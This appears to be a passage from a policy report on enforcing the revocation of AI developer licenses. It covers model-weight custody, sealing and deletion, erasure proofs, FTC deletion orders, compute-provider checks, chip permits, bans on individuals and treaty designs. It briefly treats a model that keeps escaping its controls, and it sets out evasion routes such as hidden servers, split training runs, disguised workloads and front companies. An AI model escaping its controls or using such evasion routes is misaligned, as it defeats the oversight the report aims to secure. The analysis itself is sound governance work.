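The authority should halt training, new releases and risky internal use at once. Only the older, well-understood service should continue, with control passing immediately from the company to the temporary operator. With this split, the plan would probably make revocation more credible, at least for misconduct by managers. It would help less against a dangerous model that customers can't do without, because no notice period is safe and the substitute may perform worse.

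Developers might also benefit from having as many critical customers as possible, since each one makes revocation more disruptive. The license could forbid developers to serve a hospital or power grid that has no working fallback. Once a year, the authority could test this by making each developer move a tenth of its critical customers to their fallbacks for a day. A developer whose customers couldn't switch would have to stop accepting new critical customers until they could.

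## What happens to the model weights after revocation

When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission revokes a license, 42 U.S.C. 2236(c) lets it immediately take back all the special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium) the licensee holds. An AI licensing authority would want the same power over model weights, but a company that hands them over may still have another copy.

### Why a regulator can take back uranium

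Congress used the word "retake" in 1954 because the federal government owned all of this material and operators could only use it. The power remained after private ownership became legal in 1964. The NRC's *Modification and revocation of licenses*, a rule for companies licensed to hold such material, lets the NRC take it after a suspension or modification as well as after a revocation. In cases of extreme importance to national defense or public safety, the NRC can take the material before going through the usual procedures.

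This works because nuclear fuel is easy to count and hard to move. A large American reactor may hold 193 fuel assemblies, each about four meters long, weighing more than half a ton and marked with a serial number. Used fuel is so radioactive that it can travel only in heavy shielded casks. An inspector who finds every assembly on the operator's list knows where the fuel is, and the operator can't run the reactor without that fuel. The NRC might not need to move the fuel, since it could take legal control of it and post guards.

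A model with a trillion weights, by contrast, is a one-terabyte file that fits on a single drive. It can run on a single server with eight chips of 192 gigabytes each, because their combined 1,536 gigabytes of memory can hold the weights and the model's working data. One server couldn't serve millions of customers or train a successor, but a small team could use the model on it. Copying the file over a 10-gigabit network connection takes about 13 minutes (8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^10 bits a second = 800 seconds).

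A developer keeps many copies of a model's weights for ordinary business reasons. If it serves customers from 5,000 servers that each hold the weights in memory, it has 5,000 copies there, plus backups, versions saved during training and files at compute providers. An authority could seize all of these and still miss a copy on an engineer's test machine.

### Duties that outlast permission to operate

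Under nuclear law, an operator remains responsible for its site after it loses permission to run the plant. In Britain, this "period of responsibility" normally ends only when the regulator confirms in writing that nothing on the site is still a radiation danger, or when someone else takes over the site under a new license. Until then, the regulator can give the former operator safety directions, and the operator is liable for harm.

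An American operator that permanently shuts a reactor loses permission to run it but keeps a license to possess the site. It normally has up to 60 years to finish decommissioning. The NRC will release the site for unrestricted use only if the remaining contamination would give a person no more than 25 millirem of radiation a year, less than a tenth of the natural background dose in the United States. The operator must show in advance that it can pay for the work, usually through a trust fund outside its control.

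An AI authority could copy this split. Revocation would end the company's permission to train and run models, but the company would still have to guard the weights, maintain the register of copies and admit inspectors. These duties should be set by the law itself, because license conditions might lapse when the license is revoked.

If the company went bankrupt, a trustee who had to raise money for creditors would want to sell the weights, which might be the company's most valuable asset. The law should therefore bind the trustee and any buyer, and the money for guarding the weights should be kept in a separate fund.

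The duties would also need an end date. The authority could release the company from them once anyone can download a model at least as capable, which would probably take a few years. The EU's code of practice uses the same test to exempt models from its security duties.

### Leaving the weights where they are

The simplest option is to let the former licensee keep the weights but forbid it to run, copy or modify them. Inspectors would check access logs and chip use at the sites where the company stores the weights. Nobody would have to move them, and the company could resume work quickly if a court overturned the revocation.

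Inspectors would struggle to enforce the ban, though. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it is difficult to monitor all use of a model because inspectors would have to know about every copy. They suggest using strong security to keep the weights from leaving a data center, then monitoring that data center closely. Most of the methods they reviewed still needed years of research in 2024, but they think physical inspections can often substitute for the missing technology.

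This approach only works if nobody has already taken the weights elsewhere. A server with eight chips might draw 11 kilowatts, about as much as four or five electric ovens, so a hidden one would be hard to spot from an electricity bill. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and staff interviews to be effective, and these are probably the best chance of finding such a server.

A ban on use suits a suspension better, because a suspended company wants its license back and so has a good reason to obey.

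### Sealing the weights under inspection

The authority could instead order the company to encrypt one copy of the weights, delete the others and lock the encrypted drive in a room with seals and cameras. Inspectors would visit to check the seals and compare the file's digital fingerprint with the one on record.

Nobody should be able to open the file alone. A method from 1979 splits an encryption key into, say, five shares, so that any three can rebuild the key but two reveal nothing about it. The company, the authority, the company's home government and two other member states could each hold one share. The company could not secretly restart the model from the sealed copy, and no single government could take the model for itself.

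Seals alone don't prevent a breach, as North Korea showed. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it stored about 8,000 used fuel rods under International Atomic Energy Agency seals and cameras. In December 2002 it removed the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. The agency knew immediately but couldn't stop it, and North Korea announced the next year that it had finished extracting the plutonium. The extraction took months, which left some time for diplomacy, whereas a developer that broke the seal on an unencrypted drive could have a working copy of the weights in 13 minutes.

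Splitting the key removes that danger for the sealed copy, but not for an unencrypted copy made earlier. Someone had to decrypt the weights whenever the company ran the model, so the authority should ask who could have saved them then.

### Giving the weights to a custodian

A custodian would hold the weights on its own premises, so the authority would not have to rely on the company's buildings or guards. The software industry has a modest version of this arrangement, called escrow. A supplier deposits its source code with an outside firm, which releases the code to customers if the supplier goes out of business.

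The developer would deliver the weights file, and the custodian would confirm that its fingerprint matched the model named in the revocation order. The custodian would then load the model once and repeat a few old tests, because the fingerprint would match even if the developer had originally registered the wrong file. After that, inspectors would audit the custodian as they had audited the developer. The custodian should meet at least the security level in the original license.

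A custodian with several revoked models would be an attractive target for thieves and foreign intelligence services. A government laboratory might be secure enough, but its government might be tempted to use the models. The custodian should therefore hold only encrypted weights, with shares of the decryption key held elsewhere. While a service is being wound down, its temporary operator needs usable weights, so full custody would begin only after the service had ended.

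Neither of the American bills from July provides for a custodian. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the House, doesn't require a developer under an emergency order to surrender, preserve or delete the weights.

### Transferring the weights to another licensee

Another licensed developer could buy the weights, which would preserve a useful model and raise money for the old company's creditors. The buyer would need its own approved safety case for the model. Before approving the sale, inspectors would check who owned the buyer, because the managers who lost the license could otherwise set up a new company and buy the weights back.

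The seller might also keep a copy. The buyer would have a commercial reason to watch for one, since a secret competitor would reduce the value of its purchase. But the buyer would have no right to search the seller's servers, so the authority would still need to do that.

Transferring the weights to another licensee could strengthen a company that was already dominant. A developer that expected to get a rival's models cheaply might also encourage the authority to revoke the rival's license. An auction would reduce that incentive, as would barring any licensee that had supplied evidence for the revocation from acquiring the models. But with only five or six licensees, there might be few bidders left.

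### Deleting the weights

Deleting the weights is attractive because nobody would have to guard them afterward. The developer would wipe every copy listed in its register and swear that no others remained. Inspectors would check the register against storage records and backup logs, and could physically destroy the most important drives.

Deleting the weights would also destroy evidence. Investigators may need to rerun the model to learn why it escaped its controls or whether the developer falsified a test. The developer may need it too, to show a court that the authority was wrong. If the court agreed, the developer would have to train the model again, which could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

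The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a developer that receives a shutdown order to preserve the model's weights and records of its activity. But the bill doesn't set a time limit for preserving the weights or a security standard for storing them.

An old model can also be a useful fallback. The bill calls for the Department of Homeland Security to consider measures that include moving operations from a dangerous model to an earlier version. This would be impossible if the developer had deleted all of its older models.

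No one can prove that a company has deleted every copy of a model's weights. Suppose 40 people once had enough access to copy the weights, and each independently had a 1 percent chance of keeping a copy. The chance that at least one copy survived would be about 33 percent (1 − 0.99^40). The 1 percent figure is invented, but the example shows why a company could follow a deletion order honestly and still be wrong in believing that no copies remain.

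### What a proof of erasure establishes

Computer scientists have developed protocols that can prove a narrower claim, that a particular device has erased almost all of its memory. In the simplest version, the inspector sends the device enough random data to fill its memory, then asks for the data back. A device that returns all of it has no room left for the old contents, provided that it couldn't communicate with other machines during the test. Otherwise, its operator could store the random data on another machine and fetch it when the inspector asked.

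*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024) presents three protocols to deter that kind of outside help. One is simple but requires a lot of communication. In the other two, the device starts from a short random seed and calculates a long series of values, many of which depend on earlier ones. The device has to fill its memory with these values because it can't recalculate them quickly enough when the inspector asks for some at random. The proofs guarantee that all but a small part of the memory is erased.

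This research mostly concerns small devices. *Software-Based Memory Erasure* draws on earlier work about connected gadgets with little computing power, and *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) cites similar work on sensors and Internet-connected devices. Applying these methods to a data center would be a considerable step up in scale. A 100-gigabit connection could fill a server's 1.5 terabytes of chip memory in about two minutes, but it would take about three months to fill 100 petabytes of storage.

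The small unproven part can also matter more on a large device. Solid-state drives have spare space that ordinary software can't reach, often 7 percent or more of their capacity. On a 10-terabyte drive, 7 percent is 700 gigabytes, enough to hold a trillion weights compressed to half a byte each if someone had altered the drive's internal software to hide them there.

Even a perfect proof of erasure would cover only the devices the inspector tested, at the time of the test. It would be most useful for hardware that will stay in use, such as rented servers that another customer needs. For a few backup drives, having an inspector shred them would probably work just as well.

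### Model deletion orders from the Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces laws against unfair and deceptive business practices, probably has more experience than any other regulator in ordering companies to delete models. It has usually done so when a company built a model with data it had no right to use.

The best-documented case is Everalbum, a photo storage company that the FTC accused of applying facial recognition without the consent it had promised to obtain. The FTC released a proposed order on January 11, 2021, according to Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021). The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 90 days to delete any model developed even partly with its app users' biometric data. The company had to confirm the deletion in a written statement sworn under penalty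 of perjury.

The company could keep anything the law required it to preserve, such as evidence for a lawsuit, but had to describe the material and explain why it was keeping it. Once that duty ended, it had 30 days to delete the material and swear to that as well. The FTC could demand records and interview willing employees, but the order didn't require an outsider to search the company's servers. The company's facial recognition business survived the deletion of the models and was still operating in May 2021.

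Other orders followed:

- **WW, formerly Weight Watchers.** The company's app collected data from children as young as eight without their parents' permission. A court approved the order on March 3, 2022, with a $1.5 million penalty, according to the FTC. The law firm Wiley's *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Childrens Personal Information* (2022) notes that WW also had 90 days to delete its models and had to send a sworn statement.
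- **An education technology company.** In May 2023 the FTC proposed that it delete models built with students' data, CyberScoop reported.
- **Ring.** Amazon's security camera company had to delete algorithms derived from customers' videos that it had unlawfully reviewed, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Algorithm disgorgement*.
- **Rite Aid.** In December 2023 the FTC announced a settlement over the pharmacy chain's facial recognition system. Rite Aid had to delete the algorithms and tell third parties to do the same, and its chief executive had to certify compliance with the whole order every year. The chain was bankrupt, so the order also needed the bankruptcy court's approval.

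The Cambridge Analytica case shows that a certificate of deletion may be unreliable. After news reports in December 2015 that the political consulting firm had used Facebook data, Facebook told the firm, its affiliates and the researcher who had collected the data to delete it. The researcher and one affiliate certified that they had. But Phillips, in *Opinion of the Commission*, found that other people or companies still had the data or models based on it. The FTC issued its final order in December 2019, when the firm had been in bankruptcy for more than a year. The order covered algorithms as well as data and required the firm to identify everyone with whom it had shared the data, according to Hunton's *FTC Issues Final Order in Cambridge Analytica Case*.

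The FTC may now be less willing to use this remedy. In late March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which it had accused of giving another company access to nearly three million users' photos. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* reports that Commissioner Mark Meador said the same day that people see deletion as one of "the more extreme measures", although he didn't rule it out.

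The photos went to Clarifai, which sells facial recognition and was not accused of wrongdoing. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reported that Clarifai certified to the FTC on April 7 that it had deleted the data, and told a congresswoman's office on April 16 that it had deleted any models trained on it. Clarifai didn't answer questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. It received the photos in 2014, so it could have used some of those models for more than a decade.

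An AI authority should ask for more than an executive's sworn statement. Swearing to it gives the executive a good reason not to lie, but an executive can't disclose a copy of the weights they don't know about. Everyone who had access to the weights should sign a statement, and inspectors should compare the statements with the logs.

### Choosing between the options

The best choice depends on why the company lost its license:

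| Reason for revocation | What to do with the weights |
|---|---|
| Managers falsified safety tests, but new tests find the model safe | Give them to a custodian, then transfer them to another licensee |
| The model keeps escaping its controls | Seal one copy for investigators and delete the rest |
| The company neglected security | Move one copy to a secure custodian at once and delete the rest |
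| The company refuses inspections | Give them to a custodian until inspectors have tested the model |

The authority should keep at least one copy of the weights until any appeals and investigations are over. After that, it should have to justify keeping a dangerous model, because even a well-guarded copy could leak. For example, it might keep a copy for safety research if newer models showed the same fault.

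### Modified and derived models

A company could also obey an order to stop using a model but continue with a slightly different one. The FRONTIER Act closes much of this gap for emergency orders, which cover any model made by modifying the suspended model's weights unless the order says otherwise. The bill lists fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, merging with another model, pruning (removing parts of the model) and quantization (storing each weight with fewer bits).

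An order also extends to a later model trained "in substantial part" on the suspended model's outputs, weights or internal representations. This second rule matters because a new model can gain much of an old model's knowledge by training on its answers, a technique called distillation. It may also pick up traits that aren't visible in those answers. In 2025, researchers working with Anthropic found that a model trained on lists of numbers generated by another model could acquire that model's preference for owls. The effect appeared when both models had started from the same base model.

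The rule covers only models developed after the developer receives the order. A developer that expected an order could train a successor before it arrived, and the Secretary of Commerce would then have to name that model separately. The bill also doesn't define "in substantial part". Developers routinely use one model to write training examples for the next, so a strict reading could block a company's entire next generation of models. After revocation, this would be a bigger problem for a licensee that had bought the company's models than for the company itself, which could no longer train models.

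Inspectors can often recognize a modified copy of a model if they can read the weights of both the copy and the original. In a sample of a million weights, two unrelated models would typically have a correlation of roughly 0.001 (1 ÷ √1,000,000), while a model and its lightly fine-tuned copy would have a correlation close to 1. A developer could disguise the copy by rearranging its internal units, which doesn't change what the model does, so inspectors would first have to match the units. Heavy pruning or merging would make the comparison harder.

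Distillation is much harder to show because the new model can have completely different weights. It may share unusual mistakes with the old one or even give the old one's name as its own, but it could also have picked these up from AI-written text that an innocent developer collected from the Internet by accident. OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had some evidence that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had distilled its models. OpenAI didn't publish that evidence, so outsiders couldn't judge it.

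If the authority tested only the models' answers, it could easily accuse the wrong company. Suppose it tests 200 models, four of which are derived from the banned one. If the test catches 90 percent of derived models and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, it would flag about 3.6 derived models and 2 others on average, so more than a third of the accusations would be false.

A developer can make detection easier by adding a watermark, a faint statistical pattern in its model's word choices. Researchers at Meta found in 2024 that training on watermarked text leaves a detectable trace, even when only 5 percent of the training text is watermarked. But the developer would need to have used the watermark before revocation, and someone could weaken it by rewriting the text with a different model.

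Records are likely to be better evidence than the models themselves. A license could require every developer to keep a list of its training data sources, including any AI model that wrote part of the data, and inspectors could compare the list with the files. The authority could also check the revoked company's customer logs for customers who had requested millions of answers. None of this would help much against a developer outside the licensing system.

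### Weights the developer has already published

An authority can't recall weights that a developer has published. Meta reported in March 2025 that people had downloaded its Llama models a billion times. Even if only one download in a thousand left a usable copy, there would be a million copies on machines in many countries.

The authority could still forbid licensees to offer the model and ask hosting sites to remove the files. These steps would make the model harder to find and probably reduce casual misuse. They wouldn't stop anyone who already had the model from using it, and file-sharing networks have no central operator that could take it down. Modified versions would also keep appearing under other names.

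The authority therefore has to act before the weights are published. The FRONTIER Act treats the release of a model's weights as a "substantial modification" when it calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require anyone to approve the release. A license could require the company to get the authority's consent first. The threat of revocation would deter a company that wanted to keep training models from publishing without consent, but it probably wouldn't deter one that already expected to lose its license. The authority should therefore secure the weights before it tells a company that it is considering revocation.

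## Rented compute and staff after revocation

A company that kept a hidden copy of its weights would still need chips to run the model, and it would need thousands of times as many to train a new one. A licensing authority could therefore enforce revocation partly through compute providers, which know who rents large numbers of chips. The authority would have less power over the company's engineers, who would still know how to train a model if they moved to another employer.

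### What a company without a license could still do

Training a model with 10^26 operations, the FRONTIER Act's threshold, would take about 69 million chip-hours on the chips from the inspection example (10^15 operations a second, at 40 percent use). That is about 29,000 chips running for 100 days, which would cost about $140 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The full cost would be higher, since developers also pay for experiments and failed runs.

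Running a finished model is much cheaper. A single eight-chip server can hold a trillion weights and would rent for $16 an hour, or about $140,000 a year. The table uses the same assumptions for other activities.

| Activity | Chips | Rent | Would a provider notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a new frontier model | 29,000 for 100 days | $140 million | Yes, few customers rent this much |
| Serve millions of customers from 5,000 servers | 40,000 all year | $700 million a year | Yes, and so would the public |
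| Fine-tune an existing model with 0.1 percent of its original computation | 29 for 100 days | $140,000 | Probably not |
| Run an existing model for a small team | 8 all year | $140,000 a year | Probably not |

Cutting off compute would therefore work best against training a new frontier model or running a large commercial service. It would do little to stop a few people from using the old model in private, and they could still do serious harm if the model was good at hacking. A provider could look for unusually heavy use, but *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) doubts that misuse such as searching code for vulnerabilities would take enough compute to stand out.

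The gap between the large and small activities is also narrowing. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third of the previous year's amount each year, then after three years the $140 million run would cost about $5 million and need about 1,100 chips for 100 days. Many ordinary businesses rent that much. Fine-tuning is already a problem, because it can add skills to an old model or remove its safeguards. The fine-tuned model would still be a frontier model under the FRONTIER Act, but the compute provider would see only the small job.

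### What compute providers could do

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that compute providers secure the infrastructure, keep records of large customers' use, verify who those customers are and what they are doing, and in some cases enforce the rules by refusing service. In one of the paper's examples, a provider denies compute to a customer without a developer license. Airlines already do something similar when they check passengers' identities and refuse to let some of them board.

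Providers have much of the information they would need, because they bill customers for chips and time. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably also tell whether a large job is training a model, without reading the customer's code or data. Providers couldn't tell what data the customer was training on, or whether it had run a required safety test.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a 2025 proposal for pausing AI development worldwide, would require providers to refuse compute above a threshold to unverified users. Regulators would inspect the providers' records. A licensing authority could use the same method by requiring every provider to check a list of current licensees. When the authority revoked a license, it would notify all providers at once so that the company couldn't quickly open an account with another one. Providers would stop the company's jobs but keep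 its files as evidence, and they would not shut down any service that a temporary operator had taken over.

The threshold should depend on total use over time, because a limit on cluster size is easy to avoid. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required reports on clusters that could do more than 10^20 operations a second, the capacity of 100,000 of the chips assumed here. The 29,000-chip run would have been well below that, although the order also covered the training itself.

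*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) describes a proposal for providers to count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a regulatory threshold. A warning at a tenth of a frontier run would come at 6.9 million chip-hours, or about $14 million of rent. Few students or small companies would reach that level, which helps answer the objection that identity checks conflict with privacy law. But a developer could split the run among eleven providers and stay below the warning level at each. To detect this, the authority would have to add up the counts from all of them, which works only if every provider knows the customer's real identity.

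### Recognizing a training run

A customer training AI could also claim to be doing something else, such as weather modeling. Ansari cites a classifier that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, but notes that nobody had systematically tested it on customers trying to fool it.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp measured the electric current drawn by one Nvidia H200 chip while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. From five-second recordings, their software separated training from other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. They then tried four ways of disguising training as ordinary use of a model. For each disguise, they tested the software after hardening it against the other three. It caught at least 99 percent of the training under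 three of the four disguises.

That is a strong result for a single chip in a laboratory, but a data center with tens of thousands of chips would be harder to measure. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) develops a similar test from data that chips already report. It cites an argument that authorities could detect a training run split among providers if each provider could recognize training on its own machines. Neither method would help much against a company that only runs its old model, because most AI customers also run models.

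A provider could make secret training impractical without having to detect it. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group could still answer users' questions, but it couldn't efficiently exchange the data that large training runs need. One group on its own would take about 62 years to do 10^26 operations. Providers could limit unverified customers to chips grouped this way.

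### American rules in late 2026

No American rule requires a provider to check whether a customer has lost permission to develop AI, since no such permission exists. The 2023 executive order would have made providers verify the identity of foreign customers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a note by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it could not legally buy. A new export rule on remote access to supercomputing took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule would stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on chip shipments.

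The rule requires a license to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows that a data center will use them to provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the bit length of the numbers it handles. At 16 bits per number, about 750 of the chips assumed here would reach the limit. This is strict, because at 40 percent use those chips would need more than ten years to do 10^26 operations.

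Two parts of the rule would be useful in a licensing system. The limit treats linked data centers as one, and it covers a customer whose ultimate parent company is based in a listed country, even if the customer itself is not. Data centers that already provided such services have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. However, the rule depends on where the customer is headquartered, not on its conduct, so an American developer that had lost its license could still rent as many chips as it could afford.

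The bills in Congress have the same limitation. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would let the Commerce Department control remote use of sensitive technology, but only by foreign persons. It passed the House by 369 votes to 22 in January and went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to The Lobby's bill tracker, *Remote Access Security Act*. A June bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). A provider could therefore choose not to report a large customer it wanted to keep.

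### Chips that need a permit

A developer with its own data center doesn't depend on a provider. The authority could reach its chips only if they were built to stop working without permission. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, call this offline licensing. In a design that Ansari describes, a permit would work roughly as follows:

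1. The manufacturer builds the authority's public key into permanent memory on the chip. The chip can use this key to check the authority's digital signature but not to forge one.
2. The chip generates a random number, which its owner sends to the authority.
3. If the owner's license is valid, the authority signs a permit that contains the number and an allowance of computation.
4. The chip checks the signature and the number, so it will reject an old permit or one meant for another chip.
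5. The allowance runs down as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the chip stops until it receives a new permit.

To enforce a revocation, the authority would only have to stop signing permits. The chips would keep working until their last permits expired. With 30-day permits, a company with 29,000 chips could complete 30 percent of a frontier training run after losing its license. With weekly permits, it could complete 7 percent, but a week-long failure at the authority could then stop every licensed chip, including those hospitals rely on.

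The circuits would take up little room. Ansari's figures imply that even 10,000 separate security blocks would use at most 400 million transistors on an Nvidia H100, or 0.5 percent of the total. But they would be hard to protect from an owner with physical access to the chip and plenty of time. One alternative is to put a single security processor in a tamper-proof case, which is easier to protect, but an attacker would have to defeat only that processor. Another is to adapt the counters already on existing chips. That would be cheapest, but software can reach those counters, and their designers did not intend them to resist tampering.

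Ansari reports that no working prototypes of this technology exist. He cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that the chips would take another four years to spread widely. If work began now, permits would become useful between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful in 2024. They thought engineers could design and test one kind of security processor in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

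Under a permit system, anyone who stole the authority's signing key could issue permits to any chip, and a government that controlled the key could shut down another country's data centers. Several member states would therefore have to share control of the key. The chip could verify only that its permit was valid, not who was using it, so a provider with valid permits could still rent chips to a company that had lost its license. The authority would need customer checks as well.

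### Ways around a cutoff

Until permits exist, a company's own data centers are the largest gap. Heim and colleagues want the same rules to apply when an AI company is its own provider, so that it can't avoid them by calling its use internal. That works for record-keeping, but after revocation the company would have to cut off its own access, so inspectors should do it instead. They could start by removing the fast connections between groups of chips. The company could then no longer train a large model there, but a temporary operator could still run the old service on the same machines.

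A reseller might rent 30,000 chips from a large provider and sublet them to customers the provider doesn't know. The authority should require the reseller to check its customers and report their chip-hours, and require the provider to end the contract if the reseller fails to do so.

Front companies are harder to catch. Ansari notes that customer checks can cover a company's real owners, its key staff and the purpose of the work. These checks have a fair chance of exposing a new company that suddenly spends $140 million, because somebody has to supply the money, but little chance of exposing one that spends $140,000. Bank regulators still miss many front companies despite decades of experience.

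Providers in countries outside the agreement could ignore these duties. Few of those countries have a provider with the tens of thousands of advanced chips a developer would need to move its work there, but a single server would be easy to find almost anywhere.

### Licenses and bans for individuals

Although an authority can't take back what engineers know, it can restrict what a particular person may do. Nuclear and bank regulators both have this power.

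Anyone who operates the controls of an American reactor needs a personal license, which requires a written exam and an operating test. It lasts six years, or until the person leaves their employer. *§ 55.61 Modification and revocation of licenses* allows the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revoke it on much the same grounds as a plant's license, and also for any conduct the Commission considers a hazard to safe operation. An operator can also lose the license for refusing a drug test. The plant keeps its own license, so the Commission can remove one unsafe person without shutting down a reactor.

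An AI authority could license people in a few important roles, as nuclear regulators license reactor operators. These might be the 20 or so people at each company who approve large training runs, decide on releases and control access to the weights. Licensing them would give the authority a penalty it could use without hurting customers. But reactor operators take exams on well-understood machines, whereas specialists still disagree about what makes an AI training run safe. The authority could reasonably test little more than whether someone knows the company's own limits and emergency procedures.

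The Commission can also bar people who don't hold personal licenses. Its rules prohibit deliberate misconduct by employees and contractors, which means doing something they know would break the rules or submitting a report they know is false. Deliberateness can be hard to prove even after a serious failure, as when a hearing board set aside the Davis-Besse engineering manager's five-year ban.

Bank regulators can ban a person from the whole industry by issuing a prohibition order. The regulator must show that the person committed misconduct, that it harmed the bank or its depositors or benefited the person, and that it involved dishonesty or a willful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety. The person can demand a hearing. In January 2020 John Stumpf, the former chief executive of Wells Fargo, accepted a lifetime ban and a $17.5 million penalty after the bank's employees opened millions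 of accounts without customers' permission. An AI authority could apply a similar test to managers who hid incidents or ordered staff to falsify safety results.

The United States has also restricted people because of what they know. In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred American citizens and residents from supporting advanced chip production in China without a license, and some Chinese chip companies lost American staff within days. An authority could similarly forbid former employees to help train frontier models for anyone without a license. The ban would bind only people whose governments enforced it.

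### Successors and helpers

Managers who lost a license could try to continue under another name. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, addresses this well in its emergency orders, which bind the developer, its affiliates, and the successors and assigns of each (whoever takes over their business or property). An order also binds anyone else who knows about it and acts "in concert or participation" with them in the forbidden activity. American court injunctions have long used similar wording.

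A compute provider that knowingly kept serving the suspended model could be fined up to $10 million a day. Over 100 days, it would risk up to $1 billion in fines to earn $140 million in rent. A provider that did not know about the order would not be bound by it, which is another reason to notify every provider. The Attorney General could also get an injunction as soon as someone was about to break the order, without having to prove irreparable harm.

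The bill defines an "affiliate" as a company that controls another, or is under its control, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. Such a subsidiary would normally know about the order and so count as a helper, but Congress should still fix the wording.

A larger gap is that people can start again. Suppose 50 engineers leave a company after an order, raise money and train a new model without using the old one. The order probably wouldn't bind them, because they haven't taken over the old business and aren't helping it. Under a licensing system, they would need their own license, and compute providers would refuse to serve them without one. The authority could then examine who was in charge and reject the application if the managers had falsified the old company's tests.

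### Freedom to work and the staff who must stay

It would be wrong to ban everyone who worked for a company that lost its license. Most of them would have done nothing wrong, and some may have reported the problem. California, where several leading developers are based, generally doesn't even let companies stop their employees from joining a competitor. A general ban would also make staff less willing to talk to inspectors, since reporting a serious violation might end their careers.

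Letting staff move to other licensees is also safer than leaving them unemployed, since a foreign developer outside the system would be glad to hire them. Licensees have inspectors and limits on what their staff may do, and that developer may have neither. Bans should therefore apply only to people found at a hearing to have knowingly broken the rules, and should last for a fixed period unless the misconduct was extreme. A barred manager should still have to answer investigators' questions, because he may be the only person who knows where a missing copy of the weights is.

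The more urgent problem may be that too many people leave. Someone has to guard the weights, maintain the access logs and help the temporary operator, but employees of a company with no future will look for other jobs. A 40-person security and safety team would shrink to 15 people after six months if it lost 15 percent of its members each month, or to 29 if it lost 5 percent.

Higher pay would probably do more than a legal order to keep the staff. A bonus of $500,000 for each of the 40 employees, payable after six months, would cost $20 million, which the company should have set aside in its wind-down fund while it was still healthy. The authority could also guarantee that time spent on the wind-down would not count against anyone who later applied for a personal license.

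## Who can revoke an international license

Sealing weights, cutting off compute and barring managers all require police and courts, which an international authority would not have. It would have to rely on governments, including the developer's home government. That government might agree with the revocation, but it might also want to protect the company, or might even own it.

### Three designs

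Under direct licensing, an international agency would issue each developer's license and could revoke it. Under national licensing, each country's regulator would do both, following treaty standards. Under state certification, the agency would leave developers to national regulators and judge whether each country regulates them properly. Other countries would then restrict trade with any country that failed.

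| | Direct licensing | National licensing | State certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds the breach | The agency's inspectors | The national regulator | The national regulator, which the agency audits |
| Who signs the revocation | The agency's council | The national regulator | The national regulator for a developer, the agency for a country's certificate |
| Who enforces it | The home state's police and courts | The home state's police and courts | The home state against a developer, other states' trade officials against a country |
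| Where an appeal goes | An international tribunal | The home state's courts | The home state's courts for a developer, an international panel for a country |
| Nearest precedent | Seabed mining | Nuclear power | Aviation, shipping and finance |

Some proposals mix these designs. Belfield would keep national rules but have an international agency monitor companies and data centers directly. He regards the difference between monitoring companies and certifying countries as a matter of degree.

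*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a model text that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an agency more direct power. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Governments would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations in advance, and the agency could refuse a run if it lacked enough access to the data. The agency could also pause a run that showed worrying capabilities.

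The agency's council would have 15 members with one vote each. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but not the veto they hold there, so the ten elected members could outvote them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with a council of just the United States and China. Neither could outvote the other, so an order against an American developer would presumably need American consent.

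### Seabed mining contracts

The International Seabed Authority uses a version of direct licensing. It controls mining on the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction and signs contracts with the mining companies themselves. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, its council can send inspectors, issue emergency orders and take a case to a special chamber of the Law of the Sea tribunal.

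Each company needs a member state to sponsor it. If a second country or its nationals effectively control the company, that country must sponsor it too. An AI treaty could copy this rule, because a developer might otherwise set up a subsidiary in whichever country had the most lenient regulator.

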